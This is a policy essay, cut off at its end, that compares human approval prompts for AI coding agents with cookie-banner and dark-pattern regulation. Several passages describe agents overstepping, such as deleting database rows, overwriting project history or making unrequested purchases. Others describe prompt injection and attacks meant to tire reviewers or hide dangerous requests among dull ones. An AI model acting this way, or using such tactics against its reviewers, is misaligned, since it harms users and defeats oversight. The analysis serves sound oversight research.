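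*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recounts those experiments and then measures how people at home and at work responded to 25.4 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked past only 9% to 23% of malware and phishing warnings and 33% of Firefox's certificate warnings. They heeded these warnings far more often than the laboratory studies had suggested. A developer with a live customer database might likewise stop more than 13.6% of dangerous commands.

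In the same data, however, users clicked past 70.2% of Chrome's certificate warnings. Chrome repeated its warning on every visit, whereas Firefox by default remembered that the user had accepted a site. Other design differences may have contributed to the high rate, but Akhawe and Felt found that users paid less attention as warnings became more frequent. They also found signs that technically skilled users ignored warnings more often. Malware warnings were almost never false, but many certificate warnings were caused only by a badly configured website. An ordinary permission prompt in a coding agent is more like Chrome's certificate warning, because it appears often and the action to be approved is nearly always harmless.

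The test may also have overstated the classifier's accuracy. The classifier checks whether the user authorised an action, and a command swapped in from outside is easier to flag because it has little to do with the user's request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published earlier in 2026, describes a harder test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far while trying to help. The classifier missed 17% of them, often because it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

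In the earlier tests, the classifier's false alarm rate was 0.4% on 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' everyday work. No false alarm rate is available for the 1,053 testers, so the comparison covers only how many dangerous commands were stopped, which is half of what an outcome rule would need. Even so, people would have to stop more than six times as many dangerous commands to match the classifier, and working on their own code seems very unlikely to make that much difference.

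### What users do with their own agents

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, though that alone doesn't prove inattention. They reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, so they evidently read plans. But a rejection may only mean that the user wanted a different feature, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans.

Many users have also switched off much of the prompting. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic puts rules that allow any command at 5%, and rules that allow anything run through a general tool such as Python at another 43%. The second kind is almost as broad, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five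 weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviews 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval ("YOLO mode"), in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Another 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, for example, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. The reports can't show how often approval fails, because people don't file them when nothing goes wrong. They do show that some prompts don't give even an attentive reader enough information to foresee the damage.

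Programmers describe their own habits similarly. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the real share is probably higher, since people rarely overstate their own carelessness. One interviewee complained of having to click "every 10 seconds", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

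Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by having an AI model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. Serious harm meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Agents caused such harm without an explicit request from the user in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

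This is weaker evidence than the experiment because flagged sessions are not a random sample and users chose their own mode, perhaps keeping manual approval for their riskiest work. The safety systems may also have flagged the two modes at different rates. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions but 3% of automatic ones, serious harm would have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all automatic ones, making auto mode look slightly worse. The flagged sessions are useful mainly because they agree with the experiment.

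### Studies by other researchers

People oversaw an agent much better in a study by Ting Yan, an independently funded researcher, than in Anthropic's data. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 11 actions that its task required and 7 that went beyond it, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who were asked to approve or reject each action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94.1% of the required ones.

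Several differences may explain the gap with Anthropic's 13.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain words, including the amount or recipient, while a programmer sees a line of code. Participants saw only 18 prompts, so they had little time to tire. More than a third of the proposed actions were unrequested, so refusing one never became unusual, whereas the wholesaler's clerk might see two false invoices in 3,600. Some actions were also matters of taste more than danger. Among participants who approved each action individually, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% let the assistant announce publicly that they were travelling.

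A second group in the same experiment wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them as prompts, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Overall, this group's blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group asked to approve each action. They felt as much in control as any other group, so a regulator would learn very little about safety by asking users whether they feel in charge of their agents.

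Programmers who have time to look can also be overconfident. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers coding tasks in which an agent sometimes delivered faulty code that still passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases where they did not, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They readily noticed a problem when the checks visibly failed.

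Approval fatigue can't explain these programmers' failures, because they were reviewing finished work rather than answering a stream of prompts. They didn't look harder because the output seemed plausible. Programmers who used agents often did no better, but those more skilled in the programming language did better. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%. This gives some support to the AI Act's demand for competent overseers, although the two groups had only seven and six members.

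The evidence that better displays improve oversight is mixed. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record that a web-browsing agent shows of its steps. Twelve participants found errors faster with the new display, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. A rule requiring clearer logs might therefore make overseers happier without helping them catch many more errors.

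### How the default changed in 2026

In early 2026, manual approval was still the default in Claude Code, with auto mode as an option. Anthropic reported at the time that users accepted 93% of approval prompts. It recommended auto mode mainly to people who would otherwise have switched off the checks, and wrote that switching to it was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviewed every action carefully.

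By August Anthropic had changed its position. On 7 August it published the 1,053-tester study, and from 14 August new sessions on its individual and team plans started in auto mode unless the user had set another default. In October it announced the same default for most Claude apps on those plans, starting the following week. Enterprise customers were to get it later, after Anthropic notified their administrators. When the classifier in auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it returns to manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

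Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a software developer's blog post, accepts that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour but notes that the classifier still misses 11% of dangerous commands. Willison worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a web page or file. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded even with permission checks bypassed, so the low success rate is mostly due to the models, not the classifier. Willison wants independent confirmation, and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do damage.

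Suppose a legislature had passed a law in January 2026 forbidding agents to run any command without a person's approval. The law would have looked reasonable, even modest, because it matched the default in a leading product. By August, it would have prohibited a default that caught far more than approval prompts did in the only large comparison available. A provider could still have run the classifier behind the required prompts, but it would have had to interrupt users constantly to reach a catch rate of about 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points higher than with the classifier alone. Unless the law also banned broad allow-rules and bypass modes, users would have continued to approve everything in advance.

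Such a law would have preserved the approval click, a record of who clicked and, quite possibly, a way to blame that person for failures. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) warns that users can become "liability sponges" who absorb responsibility for failures that others shaped. The law would also have preserved protection for the minority who read every prompt carefully, though nobody knows how large that minority is.

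*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer whose attention wears out and finds that sending every action for approval can be less safe than sending fewer. The simulation had no human subjects, but the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test is the sort of decline it assumes. Attackers could exploit that decline. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. A law that guaranteed a prompt for every action would help an attacker hide a dangerous request among dull ones.

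### Plans and rare prompts

Approval may still be useful when overseers face it seldom and the stakes are high. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. The browser warnings that users heeded most were almost never false. Microsoft told American officials that agents should send only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) also calls for confirmation before high-impact actions where a mistake can't be undone and could do serious harm. It suggests that while one action waits for approval, the agent should carry on with everything that doesn't depend on it. The overseer then has less reason to rush, because the whole job isn't waiting.

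Yan's experiment gives a reason for caution, since a third group had something close to this arrangement. An AI model let 8 of the 18 actions through and passed 10 to the participant, including all 7 that went beyond the task. This group blocked 53.9% of those 7, no better than the people who had to approve all 18 actions. Fewer prompts did not improve the catch rate there, although 18 may be too few for fatigue to set in. The prompts also did not indicate that the model had singled these actions out, whereas a browser's malware warning tells users plainly that something is wrong.

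A strong signal may not work for long either. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are tiny, but if the pattern holds, one signal makes people more careful for perhaps one task.

Plan review can prevent agents from proposing bad actions in the first place. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues had 48 people supervise web-browsing agents under four arrangements. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the arrangements based on plans. But people with a plan weren't correspondingly better at stopping such an action once it was visible. Reading a plan may even give people false confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, He and colleagues'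 *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), in which involving users in the planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately. However, that experiment used GPT-3.5, a model several generations old.

Approval at a few chosen points during a task is a compromise between the two. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that 81% of 48 participants preferred it to a single confirmation at the end, and that tasks took 13.5% less time. However, the paper's method places checkpoints where catching a misunderstanding saves the most time, and these may not be the best points for catching fraud.

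Developers already supervise agents through more than approval prompts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who set limits before the agent started, planned with it, watched it work and reviewed the results. The wholesaler could likewise combine an advance limit, such as the 24-hour hold on payments to new accounts, with a prompt that appears only when a supplier's bank details change and shows both account numbers. The clerk might then see one or two prompts a month. The browser data suggest that people can take such rare warnings seriously, but none of the agent experiments tested overseers over months of real work, when nearly every changed account is genuine.

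## What did cookie banners show about regulating a choice screen?

Web users in Europe were clicking through cookie banners long before anyone supervised an AI agent. These banners repeatedly ask for permission to store cookies, small files that a website or its advertising partners place in the visitor's browser. Some cookies are useful to the visitor, such as those that keep track of what is in a shopping basket. Banners exist mainly because other cookies let advertising companies follow the same person from site to site.

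EU lawmakers set a condition for tracking, and websites and their suppliers designed the cookie banner in response. The banner therefore doesn't prove that lawmakers shouldn't design interfaces, though people often cite it as proof. Regulators started to specify its buttons years later, and since 2025 the EU has been debating whether an automatic browser signal should replace it.

### The law required consent, not a banner

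The rule dates from 2009, when the EU amended its ePrivacy Directive, a law on the privacy of electronic communications. Under Article 5(3), a website may store or read information on someone's device only if that person has consented after receiving clear information about the purpose. The article exempts whatever is strictly necessary for a service the person has requested, so a shop that uses cookies only for baskets and logins doesn't need a consent banner.

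The Austrian privacy organisation noyb goes further. Its *Open Letter*, published in September 2026 with a coalition of 19 organisations, businesses and academics, calls banners the tracking industry's tool for "malicious compliance". That is a little harsh on websites that want to track people lawfully, since they have to ask somehow. But the directive lets them choose where and how often to ask, and which buttons to offer.

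The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, raised the standard for consent. Consent must now be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", people must express it through a clear affirmative act, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Apart from a passage that rules out pre-ticked boxes, the regulation contains little about the design of the consent screen. Like the AI Act's provisions on the overseer's state of mind, it resembles a rule that requires an outcome without specifying how to measure it.

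### What firms built

The GDPR led to many more cookie notices but about the same amount of tracking. In *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2018) scanned the 500 most popular websites in each of the EU's 28 member states, more than 6,500 in all, twelve times between December 2017 and October 2018. The share of sites with a cookie notice rose from 46.1% in January to 62.1% after the regulation took effect. In the same period, 147 sites stopped using tracking software, and only 37 began to ask for explicit consent before turning it on.

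Most cookie notices offered no real choice. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) analysed a random sample of 1,000 notices from August 2018. Of these, 27.8% only informed visitors about cookies, 68% had a single button, such as "OK", and 3.2% had one button to accept and another to decline. More than half used dark patterns to steer visitors towards agreement, such as a brightly coloured "Accept" button.

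By 2019 many websites were buying their banners from specialist suppliers called consent management platforms. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, searched the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK for banners from the five leading platforms and collected the designs of 680. Half had no button for refusing everything, and only 12.6% let visitors refuse everything in as few clicks as accepting everything. That figure slightly overstates how many banners made refusing as easy as accepting, because the researchers counted clicks and ignored the size and colour of the buttons.

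About a third of the sites treated actions such as scrolling down the page or simply arriving on it as consent. More than half ticked optional boxes in advance, which the GDPR specifically rules out. Only 11.8% of the sites met the three minimum legal conditions set by Nouwens and colleagues: explicit consent, refusal as easy as acceptance, and no pre-ticked boxes. Visitors could not have made up for the design by reading carefully. The median site that named its tracking partners listed 315 of them, and the descriptions averaged almost 8,000 words, which would take half an hour to read.

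Websites knew their visitors better than any regulator did, as the textbook case for outcome rules assumes. But they wanted visitors to say yes rather than make a free and informed choice, and they used their freedom to design the banners to get that answer.

### How far the design decides the answer

Between November 2018 and March 2019, Utz and colleagues ran three experiments on a German shopping website, showing different cookie notices to 82,890 visitors. In the first experiment, 37.1% of visitors interacted with a notice in the bottom left corner, compared with 2.9% for a bar across the top. Changing the wording and the link to the privacy policy in a later experiment had little effect.

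The largest effects came from the experiment on choices, in which 36,530 visitors each saw one of nine designs. When the notice listed types of cookie or individual companies with every box already ticked, roughly 30% of visitors on phones and 10% on computers accepted everything, compared with fewer than 0.1% when the boxes were empty.

Most visitors never touched the notice, partly because about 85% left the site within ten seconds. Utz and colleagues therefore also ran an analysis limited to people who had submitted a choice about types of cookie. They compared the results with records of about 3 million decisions on 2,000 websites that used Cookiebot, a commercial consent platform.

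| Boxes when the notice appears | Accepted everything, German shop | Accepted everything, Cookiebot sites |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.16% | 5.59% |
| Ticked | 83.55% | 98.84% |

The Cookiebot figures compare websites that used different settings, so they aren't experimental evidence. But they cover a much wider range of sites and show a gap in the same direction, of more than 80 percentage points in both columns.

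Utz and colleagues concluded from the experiments that fewer than 0.1% of users would actively consent to third-party cookies if websites followed the GDPR's principles on defaults and purposes. That figure depends on the format of the question, so it doesn't measure how many people are willing to accept tracking. When the same shop showed two buttons with identical formatting, more visitors accepted than declined.

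Visitors' choices probably didn't reveal a settled preference in either format. Utz and colleagues also surveyed 110 visitors. Of the 61 who had clicked on the notice, 44 said one reason was that it distracted them from the website. Of the 94 who explained what they thought "Decline" would do, 28 expected it to keep them out of the site.

Nouwens and colleagues ran an experiment on the missing refusal button. Forty people in the United States used a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to the websites they visited in everyday life. Each participant saw eight designs several times. Taking the "reject all" button off the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Moving the button to a second page had nearly the same effect as removing it, because in 93.1% of interactions people never went beyond the first page.

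The sample was only 40 people, mostly young, university-educated and recruited through a computer science department's mailing list, so they probably understood the pop-ups better than the average web user. Even so, when the researchers showed them a record of their choices, 25 said it didn't fully match what they wanted, and they blamed the interface more often than anything else.

### Regulators start to specify the buttons

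European authorities gradually turned the general standard into rules about particular features. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent under either the current law or the previous one. The same year, the UK's data protection authority advised that a banner emphasising "agree" over "reject" did not comply.

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, did the most to enforce the rule that refusing cookies must be as easy as accepting them. Its 2020 guidance set out this rule and recommended a "refuse all" button next to "accept all". Websites had until the end of March 2021 to adapt. In January 2022 the CNIL announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook, because visitors could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse. It gave both companies three months to fix this, with a penalty of €100,000 for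 each day of delay after that. That April Google began to add a "Reject all" button in Europe, starting with YouTube in France.

National authorities then tried to agree on a common reading of the law. In January 2023, a taskforce of the European Data Protection Board, which brings these authorities together, reported that the vast majority of its members thought a banner with an "accept" button and no way to refuse on the same screen broke the law. A few disagreed, pointing out that Article 5(3) doesn't mention a refusal option. The disagreement illustrates a drawback of deriving a design rule from a general standard. For more than ten years after the 2009 amendment, a website could find an authority whose reading of the law suited it.

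In practice the result was close to a design rule, although no legislature had voted for one. Like other design rules, it was easy to check. Nouwens and colleagues visited 10,000 websites in three days with an automatic tool, and suggested that authorities do the same. The required feature also made a real difference to people's choices in at least one experiment. No one has shown such an effect for some of the controls in current guidance on AI agents.

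But websites could still adjust many other features of their banners. In December 2024 the CNIL ordered several publishers to change banners even though they let visitors refuse. Some showed the refusal option as a faint link in a block of text beside a prominent "accept" button. Others offered acceptance several times and refusal once. The taskforce had concluded that authorities couldn't impose a general standard for colour and contrast and would have to judge each banner individually. This is slow because there are thousands of websites, and each can change its design in an afternoon.

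A refusal button also has no effect unless the website acts on it. Utz and colleagues cite a manual review of 2,000 popular websites in which 92% set at least one cookie that could identify the visitor before showing any notice. According to Matte, Bielova and Santos, whose work Nouwens and colleagues cite, 12.3% of 1,426 sites sent advertisers a record of consent before the visitor had made a choice. An inspector who checked only the screen would miss both practices.

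It is harder to establish how much refusal buttons lowered consent across real websites. Nouwens and colleagues found that consent rose by 22 to 23 points when the refusal button was removed, which suggests that adding one lowers consent substantially, but their participants were 40 Americans with little experience of European banners. On the German shopping site, more visitors accepted than refused even when the two buttons were equal. Both findings could be true, since consent can fall by that much and still be the most common answer.

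Equal buttons don't reduce the number of requests either, so somebody who visits thirty new websites in a week still has to refuse thirty times. Birrell, Rodolitz and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 270 technical papers on privacy laws and concluded that there is a strong case for moving away from "privacy self-management", where the law gives individuals rights and relies on them to use those rights one by one. They also warned against applying specific results to other cultures, periods and legal systems. Of the papers they reviewed, 87% dealt with the GDPR.

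### Signals with and without legal force

Even before cookie banners existed, engineers were trying to avoid asking users about privacy on every website. In 2002 the web's main standards body recommended a system called P3P, in which the browser would read a coded version of a website's privacy policy and act on the user's preferences. Few websites adopted it, and browsers eventually dropped it.

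Do Not Track, proposed in 2009, was much simpler. A user ticked one box, and the browser then sent a short request not to track them with every page visit. All the major browsers came to support it. But websites had no legal duty to respond, and the advertising industry ignored it (Dachwitz, 2026, *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*). The control was easy to find and use, but it had almost no effect on how much companies tracked users.

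Global Privacy Control, a newer signal, works in nearly the same way. The browser sends a single value with each page request. The important difference is that California and several other American states require businesses to treat it as a valid objection to the sale of personal data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which California's attorney general accused it, among other things, of failing to act on the signal. From January 2027 California will also require browsers to offer such a signal, so users won't have to install an extension to get one.

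Making a signal legally binding doesn't ensure that every website obeys it, and users can't easily tell whether a site has. But ignoring Global Privacy Control carries a legal risk that ignoring Do Not Track never did.

Germany created a legal framework for services that manage a person's consent choices across websites, but the ministry in charge made the services' signals non-binding at the last moment. By June 2026 the federal data protection authority had certified one such service. It's hard to see why anyone would build another, or why a website would pay to support a signal it is free to ignore.

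Global Privacy Control, an American opt-out signal, would not fit European law neatly. In the states that enforce it, companies may generally sell personal data until the person objects, so a single objection is enough. The EU requires consent before a website stores anything non-essential, whether or not it later sells the data. *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix Google* (Rijo, 2026) reports a peer-reviewed study from May 2026 which found that the signal could reduce the number of European banners but not eliminate them unless the law changed. Another system, Advanced Data Protection Control, lets users consent to specific purposes and companies, which is closer to what the GDPR requires.

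### The Commission's proposal and the Council's answer

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed what it called a "long-overdue" solution to the spread of banners, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the law meant to simplify EU data rules. One part of the proposal was a design rule. Visitors would be able to refuse with a single click or an equivalent, and after a refusal the website could not ask again for the same purpose for at least six months. Another part, Article 88b, would provide a replacement for the whole screen. Websites would have to accept choices sent automatically, and all but the smaller browser makers would have to provide a way to send them. News and other media services would not have to respect these signals.

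The lawyers Hendrik Schöttle and Claudio Calabro analysed the proposal in *Digital Omnibus reshapes EU cookie rules but leaves banner fatigue largely intact* (2025) and doubted that banners would disappear. A website must still inform visitors before it processes their data and must make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it, and a notice on the page is the simplest way to do both. They predicted that people who hadn't set a preference would see consent banners and those who had would see smaller information notices. They still welcomed the principle, partly because websites now usually record a refusal in a cookie, so people who delete their cookies to protect their privacy have to refuse again.

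The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The Council removed the signal article from its working text in June 2026. In September the noyb coalition asked unsuccessfully for the article to be restored. The governments' ambassadors agreed a negotiating position on 21 October. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the position's main points.

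| | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signals from the browser | Binding, except on media services | No obligation |
| Wait after a refusal | Six months | Four months |
| Purposes that need no consent | Four | Six |
| Main law on cookies | GDPR | ePrivacy Directive, as now |

The longer list of exemptions would remove some banners. For example, a site could count its visitors or measure ads matched to the page without asking for consent. People would probably notice the remaining banners a little more. But some banners would disappear because sites could more easily track people without asking, as Tomas Rudl notes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

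Germany thought even the four-month wait was too long. It wanted three months, with exceptions that would let websites ask sooner, and it wanted the Commission to study the likely effects before anyone changed the rules. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position.

Parliament has no position yet, and negotiations can't begin until it has one. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the privacy parts of the package, according to noyb's *Ranking*. Stroebele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the political camps were still far apart in early October, and Rudl expects a common position in February 2027. Parliament supported a binding signal in the late 2010s as part of an earlier reform, but that reform failed against heavy opposition from the industry. Parliament could put the article back, but it would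 then have to persuade the governments that just removed it.

### Who wanted to keep the banner, and why

A coalition of privacy and consumer groups argues that binding signals would let people state their wishes once instead of having to work through misleading screens. In early June, academics from many European universities made the same case in an open letter. noyb estimates that people in Europe spend hundreds of millions of hours a year on consent banners. The coalition dislikes most of the Digital Omnibus because it thinks the package weakens people's rights, but it calls the signal the only measure in the package that would simplify life for ordinary users.

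Publishers reply that the signal would cost them money. The German media group Bertelsmann says in its position paper *Digital Omnibus* that consent rates "directly affect" its ability to pay for journalism. It thinks the exemption for media services is too narrow because it may not cover the outside advertising and measurement companies through which publishers earn their money. It also objects to prescriptive interface requirements and to limits on asking for consent again, since a company may need fresh consent when it changes a product.

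Publishers' argument about lost income weakens the claim that today's consent is freely given. A binding signal would still let people say yes, so if publishers expect far fewer people to do so, much of today's consent must depend on how and how often websites ask. The lost income still matters, and a government might reasonably decide to protect the press, but it could do that openly, through subsidies or a wider exemption, rather than through a tiring consent screen.

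Bertelsmann's argument about control is better. Browser makers, several of which sell advertising, would design the new choice screen and could decide its default setting, wording and level of detail. The effect of empty and ticked boxes on the German shopping site suggests that a browser's default could be important. One badly designed browser setting could distort more choices than any single website's banner, although a regulator could inspect a few browsers much more easily than millions of websites.

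The company also doubts that a general setting can ever be specific and informed consent. This objection applies more to a general "yes" than to a general "no", because a person can refuse all advertising cookies without knowing which companies want to set them.

Google makes the Chrome browser and runs a large advertising business, so it would have both sent and received the signal. According to noyb, it led the lobbying against the article. This is some evidence against the fear that browser makers would be the main winners. Google may have expected to lose more from refusals than it would gain from designing the setting. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, attributed the opposition to the tracking industry's fear of consumers who can simply say no. Germany and France warned more broadly of harm to the European economy.

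### What carries over to AI agents

Cookie banners show that a poor interface can become permanent even if no law prescribes it. The 2009 directive required only that websites ask for consent. Websites came to depend on the answers for income, suppliers built a business around the screens, and seventeen years later both have reasons to resist a replacement. A law that merely required a human to approve each payment would let the software company design the prompt, and a poor prompt could become permanent in the same way. For instance, firms might still rely on the click as evidence in disputes long after better safeguards existed.

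Defaults are likely to matter for agents too. Suppose the wholesaler's invoice agent asks the clerk about a changed bank account and the clerk doesn't answer. The agent can hold the payment, or it can send it after an hour. A rule that required "approve" and "refuse" buttons of equal size wouldn't specify which, although this default may decide more cases than the buttons do. The clerk would be under more pressure to override a cautious default than a web user is, because a visitor can ignore a cookie notice without consequence, whereas a supplier will soon call about a held payment.

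The market for cookie banners also suggests that rules should target the companies that supply the interfaces. Nouwens and colleagues studied five platforms that together held well over half of the UK market, and found that compliance differed sharply by platform. About 26% of the websites using one platform met the three minimum conditions, while none of those using another did. The researchers therefore proposed that authorities require suppliers to sell only lawful designs. Similarly, one software company may design the agent approval screen for thousands of wholesalers, none of which could rewrite it. A regulator would achieve more by inspecting that company's product than by visiting the wholesalers.

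A legislator could learn from Do Not Track to require whoever receives an instruction to obey it. If the wholesaler sets a limit of $20,000 a day in the agent's own settings, the limit works only as long as the agent's software applies it. If the bank enforces the limit, a faulty or manipulated agent can't exceed it. A stop button likewise needs a rule that pressing it stops the agent and any tasks the agent has handed to other programs.

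However, a single preference set in advance suits tracking better than most of an agent's work. Someone who dislikes advertising cookies probably dislikes them on nearly every website, but whether to pay an invoice depends on the invoice. Standing rules also did worse than case-by-case approval in Yan's experiment.

Consent to cookies also has no correct answer that an outsider could check. If a visitor clicks "Accept", no regulator can tell whether this was a mistake, so authorities ended up counting clicks and comparing buttons. Whether an invoice is false, however, doesn't depend on the clerk's opinion. At least for tasks like checking invoices, a regulator could measure the share of false ones that clerks catch, a measure that would make no sense for banners.

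The biggest difference is who gains from a careless "yes". A website earns money from it, whereas the wholesaler loses money when its clerk approves a false invoice. The wholesaler therefore has a strong reason to want a prompt that catches fraud, and a legislator can safely leave it more freedom over the design. This doesn't hold for every agent, even at the same firm. If the wholesaler's hiring agent wrongly rejects a good applicant, the applicant bears most of the loss, while the wholesaler has to spend a manager's time on careful review. A shopping agent whose provider takes a commission on each purchase is closer still to the cookie banner, because the provider designs the approval screen and gets paid when the customer approves.

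## What can regulators achieve by banning deceptive interfaces instead of specifying good ones?

A provider that earns a commission through its shopping agent may well design an approval screen that makes it easier to accept a purchase than to decline it. A legislator who can't design a better screen or define the result it should achieve can still prohibit the provider from tricking people. Laws of this kind forbid interfaces that deceive users or impair their choices, and authorities or courts judge each interface individually. In the four-part scheme, these laws are general duties that apply only to the interface.

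A ban on deceptive interfaces covers tricks that lawmakers haven't thought of and lets honest firms design what they like. But somebody has to prove that a particular screen deceives people, and a company with billions at stake will dispute it.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces two laws that take this approach. The FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA) covers online subscriptions that continue until the customer cancels. It requires sellers to show the terms clearly, obtain informed consent and provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping the charges. Neither law prescribes specific buttons or screens. The FTC's case against Amazon produced an unusually full record of how such laws work in practice.

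### How people joined and left Amazon Prime

Prime is Amazon's subscription for fast delivery, video and other services, and most members joined while buying something else. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) describes a page that interrupted checkout with a large orange button, labelled for example "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping", and a much less visible link for declining. Clicking the button started a trial membership even if the customer then abandoned the purchase, and the trial became a paid membership unless the customer cancelled.

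Joining Amazon Prime took one or two clicks, while leaving took at least six, across four pages with fifteen options in total. Amazon called the cancellation process "Iliad" and used it in the US from 2016 until the spring of 2023. The button labelled "End Membership" only opened this process. Customers then saw the benefits they would lose, some cheaper plans and several offers of a reminder. The last page had five buttons, including one that ended the membership immediately and another that ended it when the billing period ran out.

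The most damaging evidence came from Amazon's own experiments. In 2018 its researchers tested a clearer sign-up page on a small share of American customers. The new button offered a free trial instead of free shipping, the link to decline just read "No Thanks", and the price appeared outside the fine print. Sign-ups fell, and the Prime division dropped the project. The following year a senior executive allowed improvements only if they were made "while not hurting signups".

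In September 2020 Amazon introduced similar changes across the US. By November Prime was on course to miss its financial goals, and in December executives decided to restore the old page. Amazon made further changes only after the FTC opened an inquiry in March 2021. The FTC attributes them to pressure from itself and from European regulators.

A fall in sign-ups doesn't prove that the old page deceived anyone, since a clearer page could also lose people who would have been happy members. But Amazon had surveyed departing customers, and some said they had never meant to join. The number is redacted in the public version of the complaint, though several Amazon employees later testified that it was small.

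### What the judge could decide without a jury

Both sides asked the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington to rule before trial. Its *Order* (2025) went through ROSCA's requirements one by one.

| Requirement | Evidence against Amazon | Evidence for Amazon | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, conspicuous terms | One checkout page called Prime "FREE" four times and promised "no commitments" | Expert testimony that the design made people more likely to notice the terms | Left to a jury |
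| Terms shown before the seller takes billing details | Screenshots in which the payment page came first | Argument that customers agreed to the *use* of those details later | FTC won |
| Express informed consent | A survey of people who had enrolled | Evidence that people understand an orange button beside a "No Thanks" link | Left to a jury |
| Simple way to stop charges | Many people who gave up on cancelling used no Prime benefits in the next 90 days | Research in which people found and completed the process | Left to a jury |

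The FTC won outright only on the order in which two screens appeared, which an inspector could have checked in five minutes. This part of the statute works like a design rule. The judge had years of documents, surveys and expert reports, but still thought a reasonable jury could go either way on the statute's requirements of "clear", "informed" and "simple".

Amazon also produced evidence that its cancellation process resembled those of other subscription services, and that customers were therefore used to it. This argument is worrying because, if it succeeds, a trick becomes harder to challenge as more companies copy it.

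No jury answered these questions, because the parties settled on the fourth day of the trial, which began on 22 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). A company with a six-click cancellation process therefore still doesn't know whether that counts as simple.

### A settlement that redesigned one website

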